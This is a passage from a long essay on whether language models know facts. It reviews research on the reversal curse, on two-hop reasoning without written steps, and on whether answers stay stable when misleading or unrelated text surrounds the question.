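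Their explanation is that a transformer represents the same person in one way when it reads the name and in another when it is about to produce the name, and it fails to connect the two. Overlapping names make this worse. Liam and Noel Gallagher of Oasis share a surname, so updating what the model stores about one brother may disturb what it stores about the other. A redesigned model that predicts internal representations instead of words could reverse facts quite well, but it did much worse as more people shared each part of their names. The researchers acknowledge that they also had to tell this model where in the network to find each person.

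### Order or meaning

A model might fail a reverse question because it doesn't understand inverse relations, for instance that if Carl is Dan's father then Dan is Carl's son. Or it might understand this but be unable to retrieve a fact when asked about it in reverse order. Most experiments can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because they change the relation and the order together.

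Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated them. They trained small models from scratch on paragraphs about invented families, some with both halves of each relationship ("Carl is the father of Dan", "Dan is the son of Carl") and others with only one. If a model has read only that Carl is the father of Dan, there are four questions to ask:

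| Question | Answer | Relation | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl is the father of whom? | Dan | Same | Same |
| Who is the son of Carl? | Dan | Inverse | Same |
| Who is the father of Dan? | Carl | Same | Reversed |
| Dan is the son of whom? | Carl | Inverse | Reversed |

With suitable amounts of training data, the models correctly answered more than 95 percent of questions like "Who is the son of Carl?", although they had never read the answer in that form. They did far worse whenever the question gave Dan and asked for Carl, even if it used the word "father" as the training text had. The gap was about as large for symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no inverse word to learn. It almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders.

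So in these models the order of presentation caused the failure, not poor understanding of "father" and "son". The models were small, the sentences came from a handful of templates, and most results come from a single training run. Zhu, Liu and colleagues also tried a pre-trained model, GPT-2, but didn't test it for reversal failures. Still, their result shows that a model that can't name Dan's father may have done more than memorise a string of words. These models could name Carl's son, which they couldn't have done if they had merely memorised "Carl is the father of Dan".

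### Repairs

The simplest repair is to show the model both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping chosen parts such as names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Another approach is to change what the model predicts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80 percent right on a reversal task where Llama got nothing right. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

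These methods give the model practice, directly or indirectly, at predicting A from B. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to do without this practice. Alongside facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", they added sentences that link each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The added sentences contain no information about who is married to whom.

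They prove that such sentences can be enough for a simplified one-layer transformer. The proof relies on an earlier result that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Roughly, it favours a matrix with a simple, repetitive pattern. A single couple is enough to show why this matters, if we leave out the words for the relations. Let the columns stand for the person in the question (Alice, Bob) and the rows for the person in the answer (Alice, Bob). Training only on Alice's husband requires a high score in the lower left corner. Adding the identity sentences requires high scores on the diagonal too:

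$$W_{\text{forward}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&x\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{bridge}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unknown $x$ is the model's score for answering "Alice" when asked about Bob. The nuclear norm of the left matrix is $1+|x|$, which is smallest when $x=0$, so the model learns nothing about the reversal. The nuclear norm of the right matrix is $\sqrt{3+x^2+2|1-x|}$, which is smallest when $x=1$, so minimizing it fills the missing entry with the right answer.

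The full theorems cover many couples. The right wife ties with all the other wives when the training data contain only the forward facts, and ranks above every other candidate when the data also include the identity sentences. Both results assume that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". The model therefore has the inverse relation built in, and the theorems explain only how it could come to use that relation.

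Ma and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning a Llama model with about one billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples. With forward facts alone, the model got almost no reversals right, and adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not change this. It reached about 50 percent when the training data included sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each forward fact. Guessing among the 100 wives would give 1 percent. Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names. The model scored nearly 100 percent when single-token numbers served as names, but about 10 percent with three-token names such as Catalina.

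The working version trains the model to produce "Alice" after a question about a wife, so it is closer to practising the reverse question than the plain version was. But no training sentence mentions Bob and then gives Alice as the answer. To get from Bob to Alice, the model has to combine the fact that Bob is Alice's husband with the sentence that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. Of these repairs, this one looks most like working out the reversal from the original fact.

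Masked diffusion models avoid much of the problem. They generate text by filling in a row of blanks over several rounds, in any order, so they learn to predict each word from the words on both sides. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA and Dream, on facts stated in one order and compared them with three models that predict the next word. The table gives the percentage of right answers. T-REx is a set of facts on many subjects. For parents and children, the two figures are for training with the parent first and with the child first.

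| Model | Method | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reversed | Parents and children, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3 | 81.5 | 48.3 and 43.7 |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 and 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next word | 87.3 | 2.8 | 15.9 and 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next word | 89.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 and 1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Next word | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 and 1.0 |

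Qwen 3.5, the newest next-word model in the comparison, learned the forward facts perfectly but could reverse almost none of them, so the reversal curse persists in better models of this kind.

It may seem obvious that filling in blanks solves the problem, but Jeon and colleagues point out a gap in that explanation. Training on "___ played their first gig at the Boardwalk" teaches the model to find Oasis when the blank comes before the club. The reverse question puts the blank after the club. Their answer, again for a one-layer model, is that the support that "Boardwalk" gives to "Oasis" is a product

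$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{\text{Oasis},\text{Boardwalk}},$$

where $Y$ is a stored link between the two words and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is how much attention the blank at position $i$ pays to the word at position $j$. Moving the blank changes $\alpha$ but leaves $Y$ alone, so the reverse question can use the link that training created. In a test with one-layer models and ten-word sequences, they changed only the way the model encodes word positions. Reverse accuracy was 11.5 percent with a method that mixes position into the stored link, 43.1 percent with one that keeps it out, and 99.8 percent with one that also keeps the attention pattern almost unaffected by order.

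This kind of link records that Oasis and the Boardwalk are related, but not how. Jeon and colleagues say their analysis doesn't explain how a model learns what the inverse relation means, or when reusing the link would lead the model to reverse something it shouldn't.

### Two entries or one fact

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once and retrieve it from either end, or store it twice. To find out which, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models that had overcome the reversal curse. They compared BERT, which fills in blanks, with Google's Gemma 3, a next-word model that they trained on each sentence with a partly blanked copy in front of it. For example, Gemma might read "___ played at the Boardwalk" followed by "Oasis played at the Boardwalk", so it has already read "Boardwalk" when it has to predict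 "Oasis".

On the invented celebrities from the original study, BERT got 86.4 percent of reversals right and Gemma 45.0 percent. Both scores fell to zero in a repeat of the training that never blanked out the source, meaning the person or thing that comes first in the fact. The models had answered in reverse only because training had made them predict the source from the rest of the sentence.

They also recorded the models' internal activity as they answered each question. If both directions drew on one record, the activity for a fact and its reversal should be more alike than the activity for unrelated facts. This was not clearly the case in either model. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not tell whether a change in activity was from a fact to its reversal or to an unrelated fact. In BERT, it could not tell whether the change was to the reversal or to another fact about the same subject.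 Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. A model that is about to output "Boardwalk" must be in a different state from one that is about to output "Oasis", so some distance between the two states is unavoidable. The classifier was also limited to linear patterns, and the researchers accept that a more complicated connection might exist. But the conclusion fits the one-layer theory of masked diffusion models well. In that theory, the link for finding Oasis from the Boardwalk, $Y_{\text{Oasis},\text{Boardwalk}}$, is a different number from the link for finding the Boardwalk from Oasis. Training sets both because it blanks out each name in turn.

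Wang and Sun think that such repairs sidestep the real problem, since a fact and its inverse contain the same information and should be stored as one item. But most philosophical accounts of knowledge don't specify how it is stored. If knowing a fact means having the information available to guide action, a model with two reliable entries has it available for both questions. A telephone company may print one directory ordered by name and another by number, but nobody would conclude that it has two different beliefs about each customer's number.

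It matters whether the entries would still agree after a change. If the company prints both directories from one database, a correction to a customer's number reaches both. If two clerks keep separate lists, the lists agree only until one clerk misses a change. Language models seem more like the separate lists. Berglund and colleagues report that when Kevin Meng and co-authors edited a fact in a model's weights, the change did not carry over to the reverse direction. Suppose historians discovered that Oasis had played an earlier gig somewhere else. A person who knew the old fact would, on hearing this, stop naming Oasis as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model with two entries might correct one answer and keep the other.

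Two entries can count as one known fact if they still agree when the evidence changes. If they agree only because the training text happened to contain the fact in both orders, it is more accurate to say that the model has learned two answers.

### Whether failing in reverse means not knowing

The curse invites a short argument that models do not know the facts they recite:

1. Anyone who knows that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* knows that *Abyssal Melodies* is by Uriah Hawthorne.
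2. The model cannot say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*.
3. So it does not know that *Abyssal Melodies* is by Uriah Hawthorne.
4. So it does not know that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

The opening premise is hard to deny, since the two sentences state the same fact. The weak step is inferring that someone who fails to produce the name doesn't know the fact, which the "mt" puzzle shows to be unsafe for people. Models, too, can often recognise a reversed answer that they fail to produce, or produce it after some thinking. Berglund and colleagues also caution that no test can show directly whether a model has deduced the reversal, because training teaches a model to predict what people would write, which may not be true.

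The probabilities in their experiment make it harder to explain the failure as trouble recalling a name. Someone who has a name on the tip of their tongue will usually prefer it to a random one, but these models did not favour the right composer over a random name. However, this test also gave the model the description and asked for the name, so it was only a more sensitive measure of the same missing connection. A better test would supply both the work and the candidate names, with a question such as "Did Uriah Hawthorne compose *Abyssal Melodies*, or did Daphne Barrington?" The model could then start from each name and use the order it learned. If it chose correctly, whether the names or the work came first in the question, it would accept the reversed fact and merely be unable to find the name. If it failed, it would be reasonable to say that it had learned to continue certain sentences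 but did not know who composed the work.

Some linguists think it was wrong to expect symmetry. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that logic lets us reverse "A is B" but that ordinary sentences rarely mean the same in both orders. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means that we should take mental illness seriously, while "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness" makes a different, odder point. "Night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. Models learn from such sentences, so it would be surprising if they treated every statement as reversible.

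This is a good reason not to expect models to swap words freely. But they should still be able to name the composer of a piece of music, because the answer is the same whatever the original sentence emphasized. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to expect truly symmetric knowledge to be reversible. Writers also often state a fact in one order and then refer back to it in the other, so, as Berglund and colleagues argue, a good learner that had read "A is B" would assign "B is A" a higher probability.

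Human recall also depends on direction. Most people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found it harder to recall material in backward order. In one of these, from 1995, Shu-Chen Li and Stephan Lewandowsky found that changing the visual and spatial layout of what people studied affected backward recall but not forward recall. Some psychologists have concluded that forward and backward recall depend on different mechanisms. If so, people may also use different mechanisms to recall the same knowledge, and we don't usually conclude from this that they lack it.

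The alphabet comparison understates the models' difficulty. A child who can't say the alphabet backwards can still work out which letter comes before K by reciting forwards from G. The same method would not work in practice for finding the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, since the model would have to go through every composer it had read about until one led to that title.

People's memory for pairs of items is a closer comparison than their memory for long sequences. The psychologists Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that when people learn to connect two things, the connection is equally strong in both directions. They thought people do worse backwards mainly because they have had less practice at producing the first item. That can't explain the results for the invented composers, because the random names in the probability test came from the same training data. The models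 had met those names in the same way as the right name, and they still did not prefer the right one. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as this. Still, a model with this gap may answer correctly whenever the question starts from the composer, even in wordings it has never seen. A person who could do only that would seem to know who wrote what, but to have a very unusual memory.

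## Using the fact to reach further conclusions

Answering a reworded or reversed question only requires stating the fact, but people mostly want facts for other purposes. Someone who knows that a museum closes on Mondays will plan a visit for another day without being asked about opening hours. Knowing a fact should also include being able to combine it with other knowledge to reach a conclusion, at least when the conclusion is easy and there is time to think.

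Researchers usually test this with two-hop questions. To answer one, a model must combine two facts that are linked by something the question does not name, called the bridge.

### Counting only the facts a model has

The question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" combines two facts: Nikola Tesla died at 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. The answer is radon, and the number 86 is the bridge between the two facts.

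A model could get this wrong without having any trouble with inference. It might not know which element has atomic number 86. Or it might remember only that Tesla lived from 1856 to 1943, subtract, and answer francium, which is number 87. (Tesla died in January, six months before his next birthday.) The tester should therefore ask for Tesla's age and for element 86 separately, and count the two-hop question only if the model gets both right. The fair measure is

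$$\Pr(\text{two-hop answer right}\mid\text{both single answers right}).$$

Two-hop accuracy alone can misrank models on how well they combine facts. Suppose model A answers both single questions correctly for 30 percent of the pairs and answers 24 percent of all two-hop questions correctly. For model B, the figures are 80 percent and 40 percent. If neither model answers a two-hop question correctly without knowing both facts, A combines the facts in 80 percent of the pairs it knows and B in only 50 percent, although B has the higher two-hop accuracy.

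Right answers need checking too. A model might say "radon" because an article about Tesla mentions it, or because it favours radon whenever a question asks for an element with a high atomic number. Searching the training text would find the article, and deleting Tesla from the question would expose the habit. The tester also has to decide whether the model may write "Tesla died at 86" before it answers. Most of the experiments below don't allow this, because they test whether a model can combine facts internally.

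### Real facts in 2024

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested 41 models in this way. A typical question in their test, SOCRATES, asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of them. When they ran a similar check on an older, widely used test, 85 percent of its questions failed.

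They also asked each question with the person or the bridge left out. If a model answered both the full question and a shortened version correctly, they excluded that question for that model. This rule can only remove right answers, so it probably makes the scores slightly too low.

When answering at once, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 7.6 percent of the remaining questions right and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 8.4 percent. With written reasoning, GPT-4o got 92.8 percent. The scores for immediate answers depended heavily on the bridge. GPT-4o scored 84.5 percent and Claude 82.6 percent when the bridge was a country, but they scored 5.7 and 6.7 percent when it was a year.

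Years are the bridge in some 96 percent of the questions, so the overall figure of about 8 percent mostly reflects how models do with years. Only 166 of the 7,232 questions have a country as the bridge, so the figure of over 80 percent for countries comes from a small sample. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because facts about countries appear together more often in the training data. If so, part of the success comes from training on these particular connections.

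One small open model, OLMo 7B, has training text that can be inspected in full. At some stage of its training, it knew both single facts for 110 usable questions, and it answered 13 of the two-hop questions correctly at some point. That is a low rate, but no passage in the training text contained both the subject and the answer.

### Invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out shortcuts by inventing the facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, on 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

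The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the two-hop questions when they could reason in writing, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure assigned the right city no higher probability than a city taken from another question.

A transformer works through its layers in order, so it can look up Hay's birthplace only after it has identified Hay. If the birthplace is stored in earlier layers than the marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to look it up. But facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time, which should give a score near 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the lower layers on the marriages and higher ones on the birthplaces, but this didn't help. Extra training that pushed Llama to represent Hay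 internally while it read "Russ's spouse" didn't help either.

Other ways of supplying the facts worked better, as the table shows for Llama 3 8B.

| Source of the two facts | Two-hop answers without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, stated in the prompt | Above chance |
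| One invented, the other from pre-training | About 20% right |

The result for facts in the same document is the least convincing, because a model that reads about Russ and Showing together can learn to connect them directly. The last row is much better evidence, because the model could not have read the answers anywhere. For example, it learned that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, is Scala, and had to say who created her favourite language. It knew the invented facts more than 99 percent of the time but the real ones only about 65 percent of the time. Allowing for that, it combined the two facts in roughly 30 percent of the cases where it knew both.

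### Newer models

By January 2026 the best models could answer many questions like the one about Tesla without writing anything first. Each question in a new set started from a fact whose value was a number, such as an age at death or an atomic number, and used that number to pick out a Nobel laureate, an American state or another element. Always giving the most common answer would have scored under 5 percent. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions right and 3.9 percent of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 and 34 percent. On four-hop questions every model was at or near chance.

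Missing facts explain few of these errors. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single questions correctly, and 96.8 percent of the whole set when it could reason in writing. But it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately.

Gemini scored best when the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they let the network do more computation before answering. Without them, Gemini scored 46 and 18 percent. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the test used worked examples to discourage it and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning could still have raised the scores, but then it should also have helped with four-hop questions.

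OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage longer chains. One question starts from a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and the answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The table shows how often Astra and an earlier OpenAI model answered correctly, over 20 to 50 tries, as the description of the city became less direct.

| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
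|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70 and 62 percent could easily be due to chance, and this is a single chain from a set of 24 handwritten questions. But Astra clearly has all the facts, since each version adds only a well-known fact, and it still succeeds less often as the chain gets longer.

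*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) found the same decline in models with downloadable weights, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. It used real facts from Wikidata and counted a chain only if the model answered every single-fact question in it correctly. With reasoning switched off, these models got 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions right and no more than 12 percent of questions with four or more hops.

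Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt, with invented names so that memory couldn't help, and mixed them with 16 similar chains as decoys. All the models then got 100 percent of the two-hop questions right and at least 94 percent of the three-hop ones.

### Why a stored fact may not work as a premise

Balesni and colleagues suggested that the bridge has to play two roles. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find where Russ's spouse was born, it has to use Hay as an input, and the internal form that works for producing the name may be useless for looking up facts about Hay.

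In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a more detailed explanation along these lines. They trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts. The training data also included two-hop questions that used 95 percent of these facts, while the other 2,000 appeared only individually. Zhang and colleagues then tested every combination.

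| Practice with the fact needed first | Practice with the fact needed last | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary models could use an unpractised fact to find the bridge, but could not use one to get from the bridge to the answer. We can see why by applying their explanation to the Tesla example. When a model answers "What element has atomic number 86?":

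1. The lower layers read "86" and "element" and form an internal representation of radon.
2. The upper layers turn this representation into the word "radon".

When it answers the question about Tesla's age:

1. The lower layers read about Tesla and form an internal representation of 86.
2. The upper layers now have to get from 86 to radon.

Training on the single fact never taught the upper layers to get from 86 to "radon", because the lower layers had always found radon before the upper layers ran. If $h_x$ is the internal representation of $x$, the upper layers have learned $h_{\text{radon}}\to\text{"radon"}$, but answering the question requires $h_{86}\to\text{"radon"}$.

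Two results support this. For single facts, a simple linear formula nearly reproduces what the upper layers do, as we would expect if they only convert a finished answer into a word. For two-hop questions, the formula fits much worse. Zhang and colleagues also gave the upper layers extra training on the 2,000 unpractised facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. The model then did much better on the combinations it had been failing, although the extra training included no two-hop questions.

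Their other fix is the looped model in the table, which runs the same four layers twice. The layers that learned to get from 86 to radon when reading a question therefore run again after the model has worked out 86 for itself. GPT-6 Astra also has a looped design, which might help explain its results, although OpenAI attributes them to the model being more intelligent in general.

This explanation also accounts for why a model could combine an invented fact with a real one, which surprised Balesni and colleagues. In those questions, the invented fact came first and the real one, such as who created Scala, came last, where pre-training may well have given the model practice at using it. The explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if models could combine a real fact with an invented fact that came last.

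Looping does not always enable a model to combine facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) taught models single facts about two separate sets of 500 entities, but gave them two-hop practice on only one set. On two-hop questions about the other set, an ordinary transformer and two looped ones never got more than 1.2 percent right. These models had much less practice than those of Zhang and colleagues. For each fact in the practised set, they saw about two examples of two-hop questions instead of about seven.

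Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that pass the bridge to the next round in the same form as a word in the input. When training rewarded only the final answer, the best versions scored 98 to 100 percent on the unpractised set and mostly stayed there. When one of these versions was trained to predict every word, as real language models are, its score rose to an average peak of 78 percent and then declined, ending between 14 and 86 percent depending on the run. The models could still recall both single facts as they lost the ability to combine them.

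### Whether the facts or the skill are missing

If a model answers both single questions correctly but fails the two-hop one, it may not really know one or both of the facts, and may only have learned to give the right response to a question, as a tourist might learn a sentence from a phrasebook. Or it may know both facts but lack the skill to combine them.

Some models clearly lack this skill. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pre-trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens and tested them on what he calls arguably the simplest two-hop question. The prompt states three people's birth years, adds that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for a birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The best transformers got about half right, but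 most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Since the prompt contained every fact needed, these failures had nothing to do with what the models knew. A model like this would probably fail two-hop questions about stored facts too, however well it knew them.

The skill can also take a great deal of practice. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the same collection of facts, along with questions of different lengths. Twenty thousand practice questions were enough for two hops, but three hops took ten times as many and four hops a hundred times as many. The facts didn't change, so the models needed the extra practice to learn to combine them, mostly because there were so many possible combinations. With 20 relations, there are 400 ways to choose two in a row and 160,000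 ways to choose four. When the researchers allowed only one choice for each of the first two relations, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops as well.

The large models that Detkov and colleagues tested are harder to classify, because they pass both obvious checks. They answer the single questions, and they combine facts perfectly over two hops when the prompt states them. (This skill has limits. Given a list of connections in a random network, the main models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a point, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time.) The models seem to lack a reliable way of getting a stored fact into a form that the next step can use.

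The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this is mostly a gap in skill, not knowledge. Their models could use the same 2,000 unpractised facts at the start of a chain but not at the end. It is simpler to say that the model has the fact but can use it as a premise only in some positions than to say that it knows the fact when it comes first in a question and doesn't know it when it comes last.

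Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, also argues that the reasoning is intact, but the evidence suggests that the models knew the new facts less fully than the original ones. Shi fine-tuned models to replace a real fact with a new one, such as that a certain person is a citizen of Japan, and then asked two-hop questions, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. The models stated the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time but answered only about 30 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54 percent for the same questions about the original facts.

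Shi then looked at the models' internal activity at the point where the question describes the country. In one model, at the layer where the next step finishes using this description, the activity was closer to the new answer than to the old one in only 38 percent of cases. When Shi replaced it with the activity the original model produced while reading a neutral sentence about the new answer, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent. Inserting activity for the old answer or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20 percent.

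So this model could still find heads of state about as well as before when it started from the right country. But it would be odd to say that it knew the person was a citizen of Japan, because it answered "Japan" when asked directly while the rest of its processing mostly still used the old country. A person who behaved like this would seem to have learned what to say without changing their mind. The invented facts in Balesni and colleagues' study didn't replace older ones, so a model's failure to combine them is much weaker evidence that it doesn't know them.

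A failed two-hop question should therefore count as evidence that a model doesn't know a fact only if the model can combine the same facts when the prompt states them, and can combine other stored facts of the same kind. If it can do both but still fails with one particular fact, it probably doesn't know that fact. If it fails with nearly all facts whose bridge is a year, as the models of 2024 did, the reason is unlikely to be that it knows hardly anyone's year of birth.

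### Success only with written reasoning

Most of these gaps shrink or disappear when a model can write before it answers. For example, it can write that Tesla died at 86, then use the "86" in its own text to identify element 86 as radon. Under the mechanism that Zhang and colleagues describe, writing helps because it turns the bridge from an output into an input, which the lower layers can then use to look up element 86 as they did in training.

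This satisfies the relation, because the weaker form of closure requires only that a knower can deduce the conclusion, and deduction takes steps. Few people could name the element without first saying "eighty-six" to themselves, but we don't conclude that they didn't know Tesla's age beforehand. The model still gets both facts from its weights.

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, provide some evidence that writing out its reasoning doesn't let a model make up for facts it lacks, whether by guessing or by approaching the question another way. They wrote four-hop multiple-choice questions, each with at least one hop involving mathematics, and also asked about each hop separately. When models got all four single-hop questions right, they answered about 60 percent of the full questions correctly without written reasoning, and writing added 21.9 percentage points. When they got three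 of the four wrong, writing made almost no difference (−0.7 points).

The 60 percent is less impressive than it looks beside the 12 percent or less that Detkov and colleagues found for chains of this length, because the answer options in Gu and colleagues' questions can let the model skip steps. In one question, the model has to work out that the author of the play *Candida* was Irish and then choose an Irish political party, but all four options are Irish parties, so it can skip the steps about the author. Still, the contrast between the groups suggests that written reasoning mainly helps models to use facts they already have.

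A tester should still read the reasoning. If a model writes that Tesla died at 87 and then answers radon, which is element 86, it reached that answer some other way. Written reasoning also isn't always an accurate record of how a model reached its answer, so it is worth changing the intermediate fact in the text to see whether the answer changes too.

A better reason to keep testing immediate answers is that a two-hop question indicates which facts to look for, and most practical tasks don't. Suppose a user asks for an itinerary for 7 December 2026. The model knows that the museum the user wants to see closes on Mondays, and it can work out that the date is a Monday. If it writes down the day of the week and the opening hours, it will probably move the visit. If it writes down neither, it may schedule the visit for that day, although it would have answered correctly if asked whether the museum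 was open. People make this mistake too, and we say that they knew but didn't think. A model that made it with most of what it knew would still know when the museum was open, but the user would have to think to ask.

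## Keeping the answer when the surroundings of the question change

A model may retrieve the right fact and still not give it because of something else in the prompt. Questions usually follow earlier messages, documents, a developer's instructions or the user's own opinion, and a fact is not much use if any of these can make the model answer differently. Paraphrase tests don't cover this, because they change the wording of the question. The tests in this section ask for the same fact, usually in exactly the same words, and change something around the question.

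The nearest philosophical equivalent is Nozick's adherence condition, which requires that a knower would still believe the fact in what the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations* calls "reasonably similar situations". An extra sentence about the weather surely leaves the situation similar enough, but a statement from Oasis's manager that the band first played somewhere other than the Boardwalk would give anyone a reason to reconsider.

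### Asking again, and adding a harmless sentence

The mildest test is to repeat the prompt exactly. A model with no settled answer will tend to give different answers. If a model gives the same answer thirty times, it has a settled response to that prompt, though perhaps only to that prompt.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, went one step further and put a harmless sentence in front of the question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they told the model that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The sentence had to be on the same topic as the question without helping or hindering the answer. They collected 30 answers with and 30 without such sentences, and compared the two sets. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is

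$$C3=1-D(P,P'),$$

where $P$ and $P'$ are the distributions of answers without and with the added sentences, and $D$ is a distance between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the squared distance they use adds up $(p_a-p'_a)^2$ over all answers $a$, before any rescaling. If a model names the Boardwalk 90 percent of the time and the Haçienda 10 percent, and the added sentences change this to 60 and 40, the sum is 0.18.

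Under this definition, a model that always splits its answers evenly between the two clubs, with or without the extra sentence, has a distance of zero and a perfect C3. The measure captures only the effect of the surroundings, so a tester also needs to check that the model consistently gives one answer.

Wu and colleagues tested how well C3 predicted which answers were right across 16 models and six benchmarks. The table gives the average results for SimpleQA Verified. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer gets a higher value than a wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the measure and the share of right answers.

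| Measure | Ranking score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.823 | 0.166 |
| Agreement over repeated answers | 0.792 | 0.393 |
| Agreement over paraphrases | 0.773 | 0.411 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.490 | 0.778 |

C3 ranks answers only slightly better than plain repetition does. Its lead in calibration is larger but less meaningful, because the models got most of these questions wrong, and any measure that gave lower values overall would have come closer to their accuracy. The models' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

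A stable answer can also be wrong. C3's ranking score was only 0.597 on a set of high-school statistics questions, and Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions that models answered wrongly but very consistently. They suggest that the models share misconceptions from training.

### Misleading text

Early work on distraction tested BERT on LAMA's fill-in-the-blank sentences. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, took sentences that the larger BERT had completed correctly and put a wrong word and a question mark in front of them. BERT completed "Platonism is named after ___" with Plato, but after "Cicero?" it answered Cicero. In the largest group of facts, BERT lost 59.9 percent of its right answers when the added word was a wrong answer that it had already ranked highly. It still lost 22.1 percent when the word was random,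 such as "Dinosaurs?" before a question about Munich. Putting twenty short sentences like "Good to know" between the misleading word and the question reduced the loss to 41.2 percent.

In the same study, Kassner and Schütze inserted "not" into the sentences. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", although the negation should have changed its answer. A test that rewarded only stability would give BERT a perfect score here, so a good test also includes small changes that alter the right answer.

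Xu and colleagues tested newer models under heavier pressure. They collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time, each with about eight related facts and a plausible wrong answer. For the main comparison, they kept only facts that a model had got right in all 30 tries, which would count as known under repeated sampling. They then showed the model either a conversation among other "agents" or a text attributed to a source. The conversation or text either asserted the wrong answer or made true remarks about the wrong person or thing.

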